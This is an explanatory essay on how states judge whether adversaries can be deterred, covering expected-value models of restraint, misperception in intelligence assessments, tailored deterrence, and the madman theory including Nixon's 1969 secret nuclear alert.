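# How states judge whether an adversary can be deterred, and how often they are wrong

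## What it means to say an adversary can be deterred

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect failure or punishment. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling worked out how two nuclear powers might keep each other from attacking. The practice is older, and governments use it to prevent invasions, arms programmes and terrorist attacks as well as nuclear attacks. Before they rely on a threat, they have to judge whether the adversary would respond to it.

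A government that expects its threats to fail has few good choices. It can give way or launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a future threat. The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested partly on the judgment that threats would fail. In 2025 and 2026, the question of whether threats would work also came up over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some people argue that no threat would stop certain governments and companies from building it. Others want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

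### Threats, promises and belief

A threat can work by denial, which means making the act fail, or by punishment, which means inflicting harm beyond the failure. Air defences that would shoot down a bomber force are a form of denial, and a promise to bomb the attacker's cities in return is a form of punishment. Gary Schaub, in a chapter of Lowther's *Thinking about Deterrence* (2013), treats both as ways to shift the adversary's comparison between the expected values of defying the threat and complying with it. Denial reduces the benefits of defiance, and punishment increases the harm that results from it.

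The value of complying can change too. The *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept*, a US military doctrine paper from 2006, tells commanders to encourage restraint as well as to threaten, by convincing the adversary that holding back would leave it in an acceptable position. This is usually called assurance, a credible promise that an actor which refrains will not be harmed anyway. The paper recommends it because a threat can fail even against an adversary that expects to lose by acting, if it expects to lose more by doing nothing. Its example is Japan before the Pacific war. Many senior Japanese officers knew that defeat was likely, but Japan's leaders thought a long war with the United States was a lesser evil than the loss of international standing that came with losing access to raw materials.

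Threats and promises both depend on the target believing them. In the standard usage set out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002), a threat is more credible the more likely the target thinks the defender is to carry it out. Credibility is often hard to achieve. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) points out that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the side that made them. Military superiority does not remove this difficulty, because an adversary fighting for its regime's survival may doubt that a stronger power with less at stake would bear the losses of a war.

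Calling a country or leader "deterrable" is incomplete without specifying an act and a threat. It means that this actor would refrain from this act if it believed this threat. A state might build a nuclear weapon to protect its regime, whatever sanctions its neighbours impose, and still never use it because doing so would probably end the regime. Whether an actor can be deterred can also change during a war, since a regime that already expects to fall has little more to lose. The *Joint Operating Concept* warned commanders that it might be impossible to deter an enemy from using weapons of mass destruction while defeating its forces.

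An actor is undeterrable if no threat the deterring side could credibly make would hold it back. This is a much stronger claim than saying the actor was undeterred, which means only that a threat failed. A state that can be deterred may still go undeterred if the threat comes too late or the state misunderstands it.

### The condition for restraint

A little algebra shows what the verdict depends on. Suppose an actor is considering some act and measures every outcome against its position today, which counts as zero. If the act succeeds, the actor gains G. If the deterring side carries out its threat, the actor ends up with a loss of C. The actor puts the probability of that at p. Acting is then worth, on average,

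(1 − p) × G − p × C, which equals G − p × (G + C).

If the actor refrains, it gets R, the value of restraint: what it expects its situation to be if it does not act. It refrains when R is greater than the average value of acting, so when R > G − p × (G + C). Rearranging gives

p > (G − R) / (G + C).

The fraction on the right is the minimum degree to which the adversary must believe the threat. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 20, this minimum varies with the value of restraint as follows.

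| Value of restraint (R) | p must exceed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Restraint is as good as success, so any real chance of punishment is enough |
| 4 | 0.2 | A one-in-five chance of punishment marks the dividing line |
| −10 | 0.67 | The actor must think punishment more likely than not, by two to one |
| −20 | 1 | No threat of this size works |

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run in order to prevail, which is much the same quantity as the fraction. Resolve is higher when the state values prevailing more or would lose more by giving in, and lower when the possible disaster is worse. G, R and C play these roles in the fraction.

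The bottom row of the table, where R is −20, matters most for what follows. The actor there expects restraint to leave it as badly off as punishment would, so even certain punishment gives it no reason to hold back. This actor is not mad and may have reasoned carefully and correctly from what it believes. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the game theorist Zagare says that a threat "lacks capability" when the target would rather act and suffer it than leave things as they are, and he shows that deterrence then always fails, however willing the defender is to fight. A bigger threat might still succeed. If the cost were 60 and R stayed at −20, the threshold would drop to 0.43. But the deterring side would need to have such a threat available and make it without frightening the actor into valuing restraint even less.

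Assurance can lower the threshold considerably. Raising R from −10 to 4 lowers it from 0.67 to 0.2. To achieve the same reduction by punishment alone, the deterring side would have to raise C from 20 to 90. Denial alone is weaker still against an actor with bad prospects. If failure means only going without the prize, so that C is zero, an actor with R at 4 will hold back when it thinks the chance of failure is above 60 per cent. An actor with R below zero will try at any odds, because even a failed attempt leaves it better off than waiting.

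The value of restraint often depends on the deterring side's conduct, because an actor may expect punishment whether it acts or not. Let q be the probability it gives to being punished even if it refrains, and let restraint be worth 4 if the other side keeps its word. Then R is 4 − 24q, and the condition becomes p > 0.2 + 0.8q. If the actor thinks the other side is as likely to break its promise as to keep it, p must be above 0.6. If the actor is sure it will be punished regardless, no threat can work. Making the punishment larger does not solve this, because it also makes restraint less attractive. However severe the punishment, the actor must still think it more likely to follow from acting than from refraining. The American planners saw this difficulty with al-Qaeda, which might well conclude that the United States was already doing all it could to hurt it and would continue either way.

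Some weapons strengthen a threat but can also make the adversary harder to deter. The *Joint Operating Concept* contains a footnote on forces that could disarm an adversary in a first strike. Such forces increase the harm an adversary risks through defiance, but they can also put its leaders in a "use or lose" position, in which waiting means risking the weapons their survival depends on. Making war more harmful can also make a threat less credible. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an article on conventional wars that might turn nuclear by accident, the added danger makes war worse for both the challenger and the defender, so the defender's threat to fight becomes less credible.

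All four quantities exist in the adversary's mind, so an outsider can only estimate them. Carlson and Dacey's *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) uses a model based on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In that model, very small changes in how a challenger values the status quo can change whether it decides to threaten. An analyst who is roughly right about an adversary's outlook could therefore still be wrong about whether it can be deterred.

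### Irrational, risk-taking and desperate actors

People who call a leader undeterrable often mean that he is irrational. The American planners defined an irrational actor narrowly, as one who decides at random, without regard to consequences, or without considering alternatives such as doing nothing. They judged such actors "extremely rare". Neither threats nor promises can influence an actor of this kind, so the only safeguard is to make the unwanted act physically impossible.

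The condition above assumes an actor who is neutral about risk. Risk-takers also respond to consequences, but they weigh them differently. With a threshold of 0.2, a risk-taker might go ahead at a 30 per cent chance of punishment, while a cautious government might hold back at 10 per cent. Attitudes to risk also affect how clear a threat should be. American officials left the Cold War believing that it helped to keep an adversary guessing about the response. The *Joint Operating Concept* limits that advice to cautious adversaries, because a risk-taker may see uncertainty as an opportunity. Zagare (2023) considers risk-taking leaders the most dangerous.

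A desperate actor may be neither irrational nor fond of risk. The problem is its low R, as in Japan's case, and a clearer or harsher threat may not help or may make things worse. The actor needs a tolerable alternative and some reason to believe that alternative is real. A gambler can also become desperate, and desperate and reckless moves look much alike from outside.

### How much rationality deterrence needs

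Deterrence can work only on an actor that chooses its actions deliberately and would choose differently if it expected bad enough consequences. The actor may be cruel or badly informed, and its goals may seem absurd to everyone else. Quackenbush's review, *Deterrence theory* (2010), distinguishes procedural rationality from instrumental rationality, which are easily confused. Procedural rationality means gathering information, comparing options and working out the risks. Instrumental rationality requires only that the actor pick whichever of two outcomes it prefers. Deterrence theorists assume the instrumental kind. Anger, fear and muddled thinking may shape what a leader wants without making him irrational in this sense.

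Quackenbush recognises that such a thin assumption of rationality has a drawback. To prove an action irrational, an observer would have to show that the actor deliberately chose against its own preferences, given the situation as it saw it, and Quackenbush thinks this is immensely difficult if not impossible. Theorists therefore assume rationality in every case. Since deterrence works in some cases and fails in others, the assumption cannot be used to predict which will happen. A government that reasons "he is rational, so he can be deterred" has skipped finding out what the adversary wants and what he expects to happen if he waits.

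Another danger is that an ingenious analyst can explain any action after the fact by inventing preferences that make it look sensible. To guard against this, Schaub suggests presuming that an actor's preferences stay fairly stable, so that any account of them has to fit the actor's choices over time and across policy areas. That seems the right test for the condition above as well. An estimate of R made only after an attack, to explain it, is worth very little.

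Zagare objects instead to how classical theory treats the side making the threat. Classical theorists often modeled nuclear confrontation as a game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both players. In that game, a defender who has been challenged does better to concede than to fight. The theory can then explain peace only by assuming that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. As Powell explains it, a state that could never credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control. In the condition above, p then includes the chance of an accident. Quackenbush doubts this solution, partly because the First World War, the standard example of a war nobody chose, appears on close historical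 study to have resulted from conscious decisions.

Zagare's own solution is to let preferences vary. Some states would rather fight than concede, and only their threats are credible. In his models, credibility is also neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. In one of them, neither side is willing to fight a war. The defender would still resist a challenge because it expects the challenger to back down, and the challenger foresees this humiliation and does not challenge. If the challenger is willing to fight, the defender concedes, so the challenge goes ahead. The simple condition can cover this case if p stands for the chance of any effective resistance, including resistance well short of war, but it treats p as a fact about the defender, when p may depend on what the defender believes about the challenger.

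### Four outcomes of a verdict

When a government judges whether threats will hold an adversary back, it can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Threats would hold the adversary back | Threats would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Government trusts in threats** | Correct: deterrence holds | Miss |
| **Government judges the adversary undeterrable** | False alarm | Correct: the government needs other means |

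A false alarm means judging an adversary undeterrable when it could have been deterred, and it may lead to an unnecessary war or concession. A miss means judging an adversary deterred or restrained when it was not, and it may lead to a surprise attack or a weapons programme that grows undetected. A miss can happen even with an adversary that a better threat might have stopped, if the government believes the existing threat is already working.

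Governments cannot easily tell afterwards which of the four situations they were in. When an adversary stays quiet, the threat may have worked, or the adversary may never have wanted to act. The American planners listed this ambiguity among the risks of their own approach, because it can create false confidence in methods that achieved nothing. After a preventive attack, nobody learns what the adversary would have done if left alone. A government can also make an adversary undeterrable by deciding that it already is and visibly preparing to strike, which gives the adversary good reason to expect an attack whatever it does. The adversary then has less to gain from restraint, and a threat that could have stopped it a year earlier may no longer work.

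## How governments read an adversary's motives and self-control

A government deciding whether to rely on a threat has to estimate what the adversary wants, what the adversary expects to happen if it waits, and whether the adversary's leaders control their subordinates. The government bases these estimates on the adversary's speeches, past conduct, weapons and domestic politics, and on some signs of whether its people obey orders.

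### Words, conduct, weapons and obedience

Leaders sometimes announce what they want. In April 1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". He took German speeches and broadcasts as warnings that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe (Yarhi-Milo, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2013). Vansittart was right, but a government that only wants to sound fierce can say the same things as one that means to attack. Governments also lie, and the political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies better.

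A leader's ideology may show what he values but not what he will risk for it. Fidel Castro and Nikita Khrushchev were both committed to socialism during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Castro reportedly encouraged a Soviet nuclear strike on the United States, while the Soviet leaders thought the consequences unacceptable. The Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told Che Guevara that it "isn't worth dying beautifully", according to *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025).

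A leader's record of taking risks is stronger evidence than his speeches, because he stood to lose something by taking them. But it can mislead once his aims have changed. For at least ten years after Prussia defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen believed that Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, was planning further aggression. By then, according to Jervis, he mainly wanted to protect what Germany had. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like the earlier ones that had prepared the way for war.

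Weapons are easier to observe than aims. They limit what an adversary can attempt, but an army built out of fear may look the same as one built for conquest. Former CIA director George Tenet said that intelligence was better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Military readiness is a poor guide even to when an adversary will go to war. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Seven months later the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from readiness, expected war in the autumn of 1939. Yarhi-Milo found a circular argument in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

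A threat can restrain a state only if the leaders who receive it control the people who would carry out the act. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. Jervis thinks governments generally see others as more united and disciplined than they are, because they see the finished policy and not the bargaining behind it. They also hear mostly from foreign ministries. In 1918 Allied ambassadors in Japan talked mainly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to a minority that favoured intervening in Siberia without American consent. Their governments wrongly concluded that Japan was preparing to do so.

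A government that misjudges how well an adversary's officers obey their leaders can underestimate or overestimate how easily that adversary can be deterred. It may take an officer's unauthorised provocation as proof that his government ignores threats. It may also assume that a leader who has decided to hold back can restrain his officers when he cannot.

### Rulers who expect to lose power

A ruler's position at home directly affects how attractive restraint is to him. *Deterring Regional Aggressors in the Post-Cold War Era* (Nichiporuk, Arquilla and colleagues, 1995) summarises a study from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. In that study, Kenneth Watman and Dean Wilkening used historical cases to examine how well the United States could deter regional powers after the Soviet collapse. They found that such aggressors may be hard to deter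 if they expect their hold on power to weaken unless they take risks.

Rulers in this position see little value in restraint, so even a small chance of avoiding decline may justify a gamble. Nichiporuk and colleagues warn that American leaders may underestimate their willingness to gamble because American leaders focus on external threats, while many of these regimes fear domestic enemies.

Argentina's military rulers may be an example. In 1978, when their position was fairly secure, they held back from invading disputed islands in the Beagle Channel, on the border with Chile. By 1982 their position was weaker, and they invaded the British-held Falkland Islands. The contrast fits RAND's finding, although Chile and Britain were very different opponents.

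Foreigners can see unrest without knowing how the ruler views it. An analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will treat riots as a warning of aggression, while one who rejects that theory may disregard the same riots.

RAND advised relying first on denial. Regional aggressors usually want short wars with few losses, so forces already nearby deter them better than forces that might arrive months later. Against rulers willing to run high risks, the United States might also threaten the army and internal security forces that keep them in power. This would endanger what such a ruler values most, but it works only if he believes that holding back would spare him.

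Wilkening and Watman (1995), in *Nuclear deterrence in a regional context*, consider the extreme case of a nuclear-armed ruler about to be overthrown. The United States could avoid putting him in that position by limiting its war aims, but other governments would then learn that nuclear weapons protect a regime and would want their own. For less extreme cases, they caution against treating strong motivation as proof that deterrence will fail. A regional opponent may care more than the United States about the outcome and still be deterrable, especially from threatening a nuclear attack.

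### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo investigated which evidence governments use to judge an adversary. She studied British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She sorted the judgements into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic state would like to but holds back when the likely losses look high, and a status quo state wants only to keep its position. So when officials argued over whether an adversary was expansionist or opportunistic, they were close to arguing over whether threats could restrain it.

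Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, they infer intentions from military strength and especially from changes in it. According to the behaviour thesis, they watch for other actions that require real sacrifice, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, because gestures that require little sacrifice prove nothing. Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders and intelligence services notice different things. Leaders trust evidence that is vivid or fits their expectations, particularly their impressions of foreign leaders they have met. Intelligence services put most of their effort into tracking weapons and base their judgements on what they know best. To test these explanations, she checked whether judgements changed when each theory predicted, and what evidence officials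 gave for their views.

When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in early 1978, President Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet motives. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw the Soviets exploiting an opportunity. Carter became more distrustful but did not call the Soviet Union expansionist until it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Even then, Vance thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. Yarhi-Milo links the force of Carter's reaction to the invasion partly to his meeting six months earlier with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, where Carter felt they had reached an honest understanding. None of the three men based his view of Soviet intentions on the Soviet arms build-up. The intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all argued from Soviet military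 strength.

Reagan moved in the other direction, and by mid-1988 he no longer thought the Soviet Union expansionist. He cited Soviet actions such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and also the impression Mikhail Gorbachev had made on him at four summit meetings. American officials still believed that Soviet military power was growing, so the capabilities thesis cannot explain his change of mind. The behaviour thesis does not easily explain why Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary for most of this period, saw the same Soviet concessions and never changed his view. The intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and did not revise their estimates until mid-1989.

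After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some in his cabinet gave more weight to Hitler's broken promises. Chamberlain changed his mind only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939, breaking an assurance that Hitler had given him personally. The British Chiefs of Staff judged Germany's intentions mainly by the pace of its rearmament.

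In all three cases, leaders relied on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence services relied on capabilities. Costly actions did change some leaders' minds, so Yarhi-Milo also finds moderate support for the behaviour thesis. Personal contact also gave leaders an advantage in arguments with their own experts. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to accept that the president might understand Brezhnev better because he had met him. In a more recent example, Donald Trump responded to North Korean missile tests in 2019 by pointing to his relationship with Kim Jong Un, a response that Louis René Beres criticises in *Complex Determinations* (2020).

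The British evidence about intelligence is the weakest part of the study, because the Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence. All three cases also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who judged correctly. Chamberlain was badly wrong about Hitler, while Reagan's impression of Gorbachev proved much more accurate, yet both men relied on the same kind of evidence. So a leader's confidence after a meeting is a poor guide to whether he is right.

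### Misreading motives and signals

People often explain their own hostile acts by circumstances and other people's by character. Jervis sees a similar bias in governments. When another state harms them, they usually attribute it to that state's motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to something they did. In 1907 a British memorandum argued for containing Germany as a threat to national security. Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, replied that foreigners reading the British press must see the empire as "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe". Few other Englishmen could believe that anyone saw the empire that way.

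This bias can lead a government to mistake an adversary's fear for ambition and respond with harsher threats when a credible promise might have worked better. The United States and Iraq later misread each other, with serious consequences.

When another state behaves as a government wishes, the bias reverses, and the government exaggerates its own influence. American representatives in Russia protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when the Bolsheviks changed their position, the representatives thought they were largely responsible. Similarly, a government may credit its threats for restraint that has other causes, which can lead to a miss.

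Governments also fit new evidence to what they already believe. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was consistent with that, so both governments took it as confirmation and were surprised when Germany invaded Norway.

Jervis thinks this way of reasoning can be sensible, because evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous and nobody could make policy while revising every belief with every report. He notes that Winston Churchill fitted Nazi actions into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. The most useful evidence is inconsistent with one of the competing explanations. While Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, he might have had unlimited ambitions or only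 wanted to unite the Germans. His takeover of the Czechs ruled out the second explanation.

Governments can also overestimate how clear their own signals are. During the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit the targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and assumed that the enemy understood them too. Bombing was also less accurate than either side realised, so the damage did not match the intended pattern. Threats can be misunderstood in the same way. A government that thinks its warning was clear may conclude that the adversary understood it and did not care, and so judge the adversary undeterrable when it had not understood the warning.

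Jervis believed that governments wrongly see hostility more often than they overlook it, but he supported this with examples rather than a count. Such a count would be hard to make because misperceptions are difficult to identify and to link to events, a problem to which Levy (1983) pays particular attention in *Misperception and the Causes of War*. Jervis adds that even a government that knows it is too suspicious might reasonably stay that way if mistaking an enemy for a friend would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

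### Tailored deterrence

Because their adversaries differ, American planners have used tailored deterrence, which means studying each leadership and fitting the threat to it. Keith Payne, a scholar of nuclear strategy, presented the idea at US Strategic Command in 1993. Faris traces its roots to work from 1969 by the political scientist Alexander George on how individual leaders make decisions. By contrast, Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, defined an adequate deterrent as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which he expected would deter any rational opponent.

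A profile may cover the leaders' religion, ideology, culture and psychology, their goals abroad, and how authority works in their government. Analysts use it to estimate how these leaders would weigh a specific act in a given crisis. Planners then choose what to threaten, and how and when to communicate the threat. The 2006 *Joint Operating Concept* adopted this method, and nuclear policy reviews under both Republican and Democratic presidents have since endorsed it.

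When governments assess an adversary's motives, they try to avoid "mirror imaging", the assumption that the adversary will reason as they would. In August 1941 Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, assured President Roosevelt that any rational Japanese would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster. Acheson did not understand how much Japan's leaders feared the alternative to war.

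A sceptic can object that profiling lets analysts justify a verdict they have already reached. The list of relevant factors is long, and there is no rule for weighing them. George Washington often wrote that Providence was guiding events in the Americans' favour, and Faris thinks this belief probably made him more willing to take risks. A British analyst could have cited the same letters as proof that no threat would deter him. Profiling the wrong person can be just as misleading. Korechika Anami, Japan's war minister, opposed surrender in August 1945 even after the atomic bombings, and asked whether it would not be "wondrous" for the whole nation to be destroyed like a flower. A profile of Anami would have suggested that Japan would never surrender, yet it did so that month.

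Institutional interests can also influence a profile. Faris argues that because adversaries differ, the United States needs a diverse arsenal, including nuclear weapons based on land, at sea and on aircraft. Planners who want such an arsenal have a reason to emphasise how unusual their adversaries are. Jervis warned against letting an organisation's main task come to depend on a particular image of another state.

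Faris concedes that some leaderships are opaque and that nobody can predict their responses with complete reliability, but she argues that a threat based on the best available understanding is still more likely to work than a generic one. This is a persuasive case for profiling in general, because planners who refuse to study a leadership still have to assume something about it, and they may assume that it resembles their own. But her argument does not address the risk that a profile will be written to justify a decision.

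Jervis's safeguards address that danger more directly. He wants analysts to decide in advance what evidence would count against their view, and governments to include people who argue for the unpopular interpretation, preferably because they believe it. He also advises suspicion when beliefs with no strong logical connection all support the same policy. In Finland in 1939, people who thought that granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also believed that Moscow would drop its demand if Finland stood firm. By the same reasoning, an official who considers a foreign leader both impossible to deter and easy to overthrow should check whether he believes one because it suits the other.

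Jervis acknowledges that these precautions take up resources and create dissent. They are also hard to apply unless the profile contains a definite prediction, for example that the leader will give way to one threat and defy another. Even a careful profile may be wrong if the leader knows that foreigners are studying him and pretends to be less rational than he is.

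## Leaders who try to look mad, and whether it works

The madman theory is the claim that a leader gains bargaining power by seeming irrational. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s while trying to work out how anyone could credibly threaten nuclear war. Richard Nixon named it and tried it on the Soviet Union in 1969. Donald Trump has often praised unpredictability in foreign policy.

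### Believable threats and doubtful promises

In 1959 Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness", about a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it meets his demand. If the war would be terrible for both sides, the victim may refuse because it expects a sensible blackmailer to back down. Ellsberg argued that the blackmailer would do better if he were "convincingly mad".

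The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, points out that Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. A blackmailer may be unpredictable, so that his victim sees at least a 1 per cent chance that he will take any given action. Or he may be perfectly consistent but have unusual values, such as not minding the costs of war or refusing to settle for less than total victory.

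Even a small chance of war can be enough to make the victim of a threat give in. Suppose that giving in would do the victim 10 units of harm and war would do it 1,000. The victim does better to give in once it thinks the chance of war is above 1 per cent. A leader known for his temper might be able to create that much doubt even where one known for his good sense might not.

Thomas Schelling similarly argued that it did not always help to be "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself". He gave the example of mental patients who got their way because others believed their threats of suicide. Game theorists have since found that pretending to be crazy can sometimes help, although McManus notes that their models define craziness narrowly. Ellsberg later said that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and had never thought the approach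 advisable.

Schelling also identified the main difficulty with looking mad, which is that a threat like "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. An adversary gains less by obeying a leader who seems likely to attack on impulse.

The condition for restraint from the first section shows how the two effects compete. With the numbers used there, an actor holds back only if p > 0.2 + 0.8q, where p is the chance that the leader attacks if the actor defies him and q is the chance that he attacks even if the actor obeys.

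| How the actor sees the leader | p | q | p must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | It defies him |
| Violent when crossed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | It obeys |
| Violent whatever others do | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | It defies him |

The last leader makes the most believable threat of the three, but it fails because obedience offers hardly any protection.

### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

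Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war there, an approach he called "the Madman Theory" when he described it to his aide H. R. Haldeman in 1968. His faith in threats came partly from the example of Dwight Eisenhower, whose vice-president he had been. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear threat against China had helped to end the Korean War in 1953. State Department officials looked into this in 1965 and found messages that China might conceivably have taken as a nuclear threat, but no record of the explicit warning Eisenhower remembered. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) think that such signals probably had little effect on Mao Zedong's decisions.

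In July 1969 Nixon warned Hanoi that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks produced a solution by 1 November. His staff drew up plans to bomb North Vietnam and mine its ports, and one planning paper included nuclear strikes on supply routes. In October he called off the attack and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, doubted that the attack would be decisive, and Nixon worried about the large anti-war protests due that month and the next.

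The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes how American commanders stopped training flights, kept radio silence and raised the readiness of their nuclear bombers. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, moved warships into the Gulf of Aden and shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam. In the last days of the alert, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska.

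Nixon hoped that Soviet leaders would connect these movements with Vietnam, conclude that he might be about to do something extreme, and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Haldeman wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using signals around the world "to try to jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

The plan required Soviet leaders to draw several correct conclusions from very little information. The American public and allied governments were not supposed to notice the alert. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the bomber force that its actions should be "discernible to the Soviets" but not "threatening". An alert that met these conditions seems unlikely to have convinced anyone that Nixon was losing control of himself.

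There is little sign that the alert worked. The Soviet navy noticed the ships in the Gulf of Aden, but on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge 2020) cites later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they had noticed changes in American forces but did not know what they meant. Burr and Kimball had found no mention of the alert in Soviet memoirs. These accounts differ on how much Moscow noticed, but they agree that the alert did not change Soviet policy on Vietnam.

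Sagan and Suri (2003) concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon's nuclear alert had "produced the worst of all worlds", because it was both dangerous and ineffective. The bomber force relaxed some of its peacetime safety rules, and a nuclear-armed B-52 came close to an accident. Commanders also resisted some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, so a Soviet analyst would have been wrong to assume that every movement reflected his wishes.

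Even American officers did not know what the alert was for. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that its success was hard to measure because its objectives were "unknown". State Department historians with access to the classified files could not settle the question either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Besides the Vietnam explanation, they considered whether Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, which was then in a border dispute with Moscow. Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation, but Soviet officials had no access to it.

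Nixon and Kissinger held on to the idea after the failure. In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think they might be crazy.

### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus thinks it is too simple to ask whether the madman theory is true, because opponents can think a leader mad in different ways. They may believe that he weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or that he sometimes acts without weighing consequences at all. They may expect either kind of madness only on certain issues or when someone provokes him, or they may see it as part of his general character. She predicts a different effect for each combination.

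| How opponents see the leader | What they expect of him | Predicted effect on his bargaining | McManus's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | He will pay almost any price for this aim but is reasonable about others | Helpful | Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland |
| Irrational when provoked | He may lash out if someone crosses him | Potentially helpful | Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin |
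| Extreme preferences on everything | He will always want more and does not mind war | Harmful | Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion |
| Irrational in general | He may attack at any time because of a mood or delusion | Harmful | Muammar Gaddafi in the 1980s |

Hitler is her example of success. In September 1938 he demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with many ethnic Germans. Neville Chamberlain had just described him as "half mad", and the British foreign secretary had called him a madman "for all practical purposes". But they expected him to pursue his extreme aim logically, and they hoped he wanted only to unite the Germans, in which case the Sudetenland would satisfy him. He turned out to want much more. British leaders had put him in the first row of the table when he belonged in the third, and he benefited from their mistake for about six months.

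Khrushchev did less well. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a treaty with East Germany, and threatened to cut off their access to Berlin if they did not. He backed this with drunken talk of nuclear war. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, thought him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". Nixon, who met him in Moscow, decided his table-pounding was for show. Khrushchev also moved missiles to bases near Berlin to frighten Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them. He eventually settled for a summit with Eisenhower.

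Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961. When Kennedy told him that a nuclear exchange would kill seventy million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev looked at him, Kennedy said, "as if to say, 'So what?'" Seitz and Talmadge report that this only strengthened Kennedy's determination. Khrushchev ordered the test of an enormous hydrogen bomb, but by the time it took place he had given up his demand and walled off West Berlin.

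The United States chose force over concessions against Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. It bombed Libya in 1986, hitting a compound that contained Gaddafi's home, and overthrew Saddam in 2003. McManus links both decisions to a belief among American officials that neither man would ever behave reasonably. She acknowledges that the United States was far stronger than Libya or Iraq. A weaker opponent with the same opinion of Gaddafi might have had to give him what he wanted.

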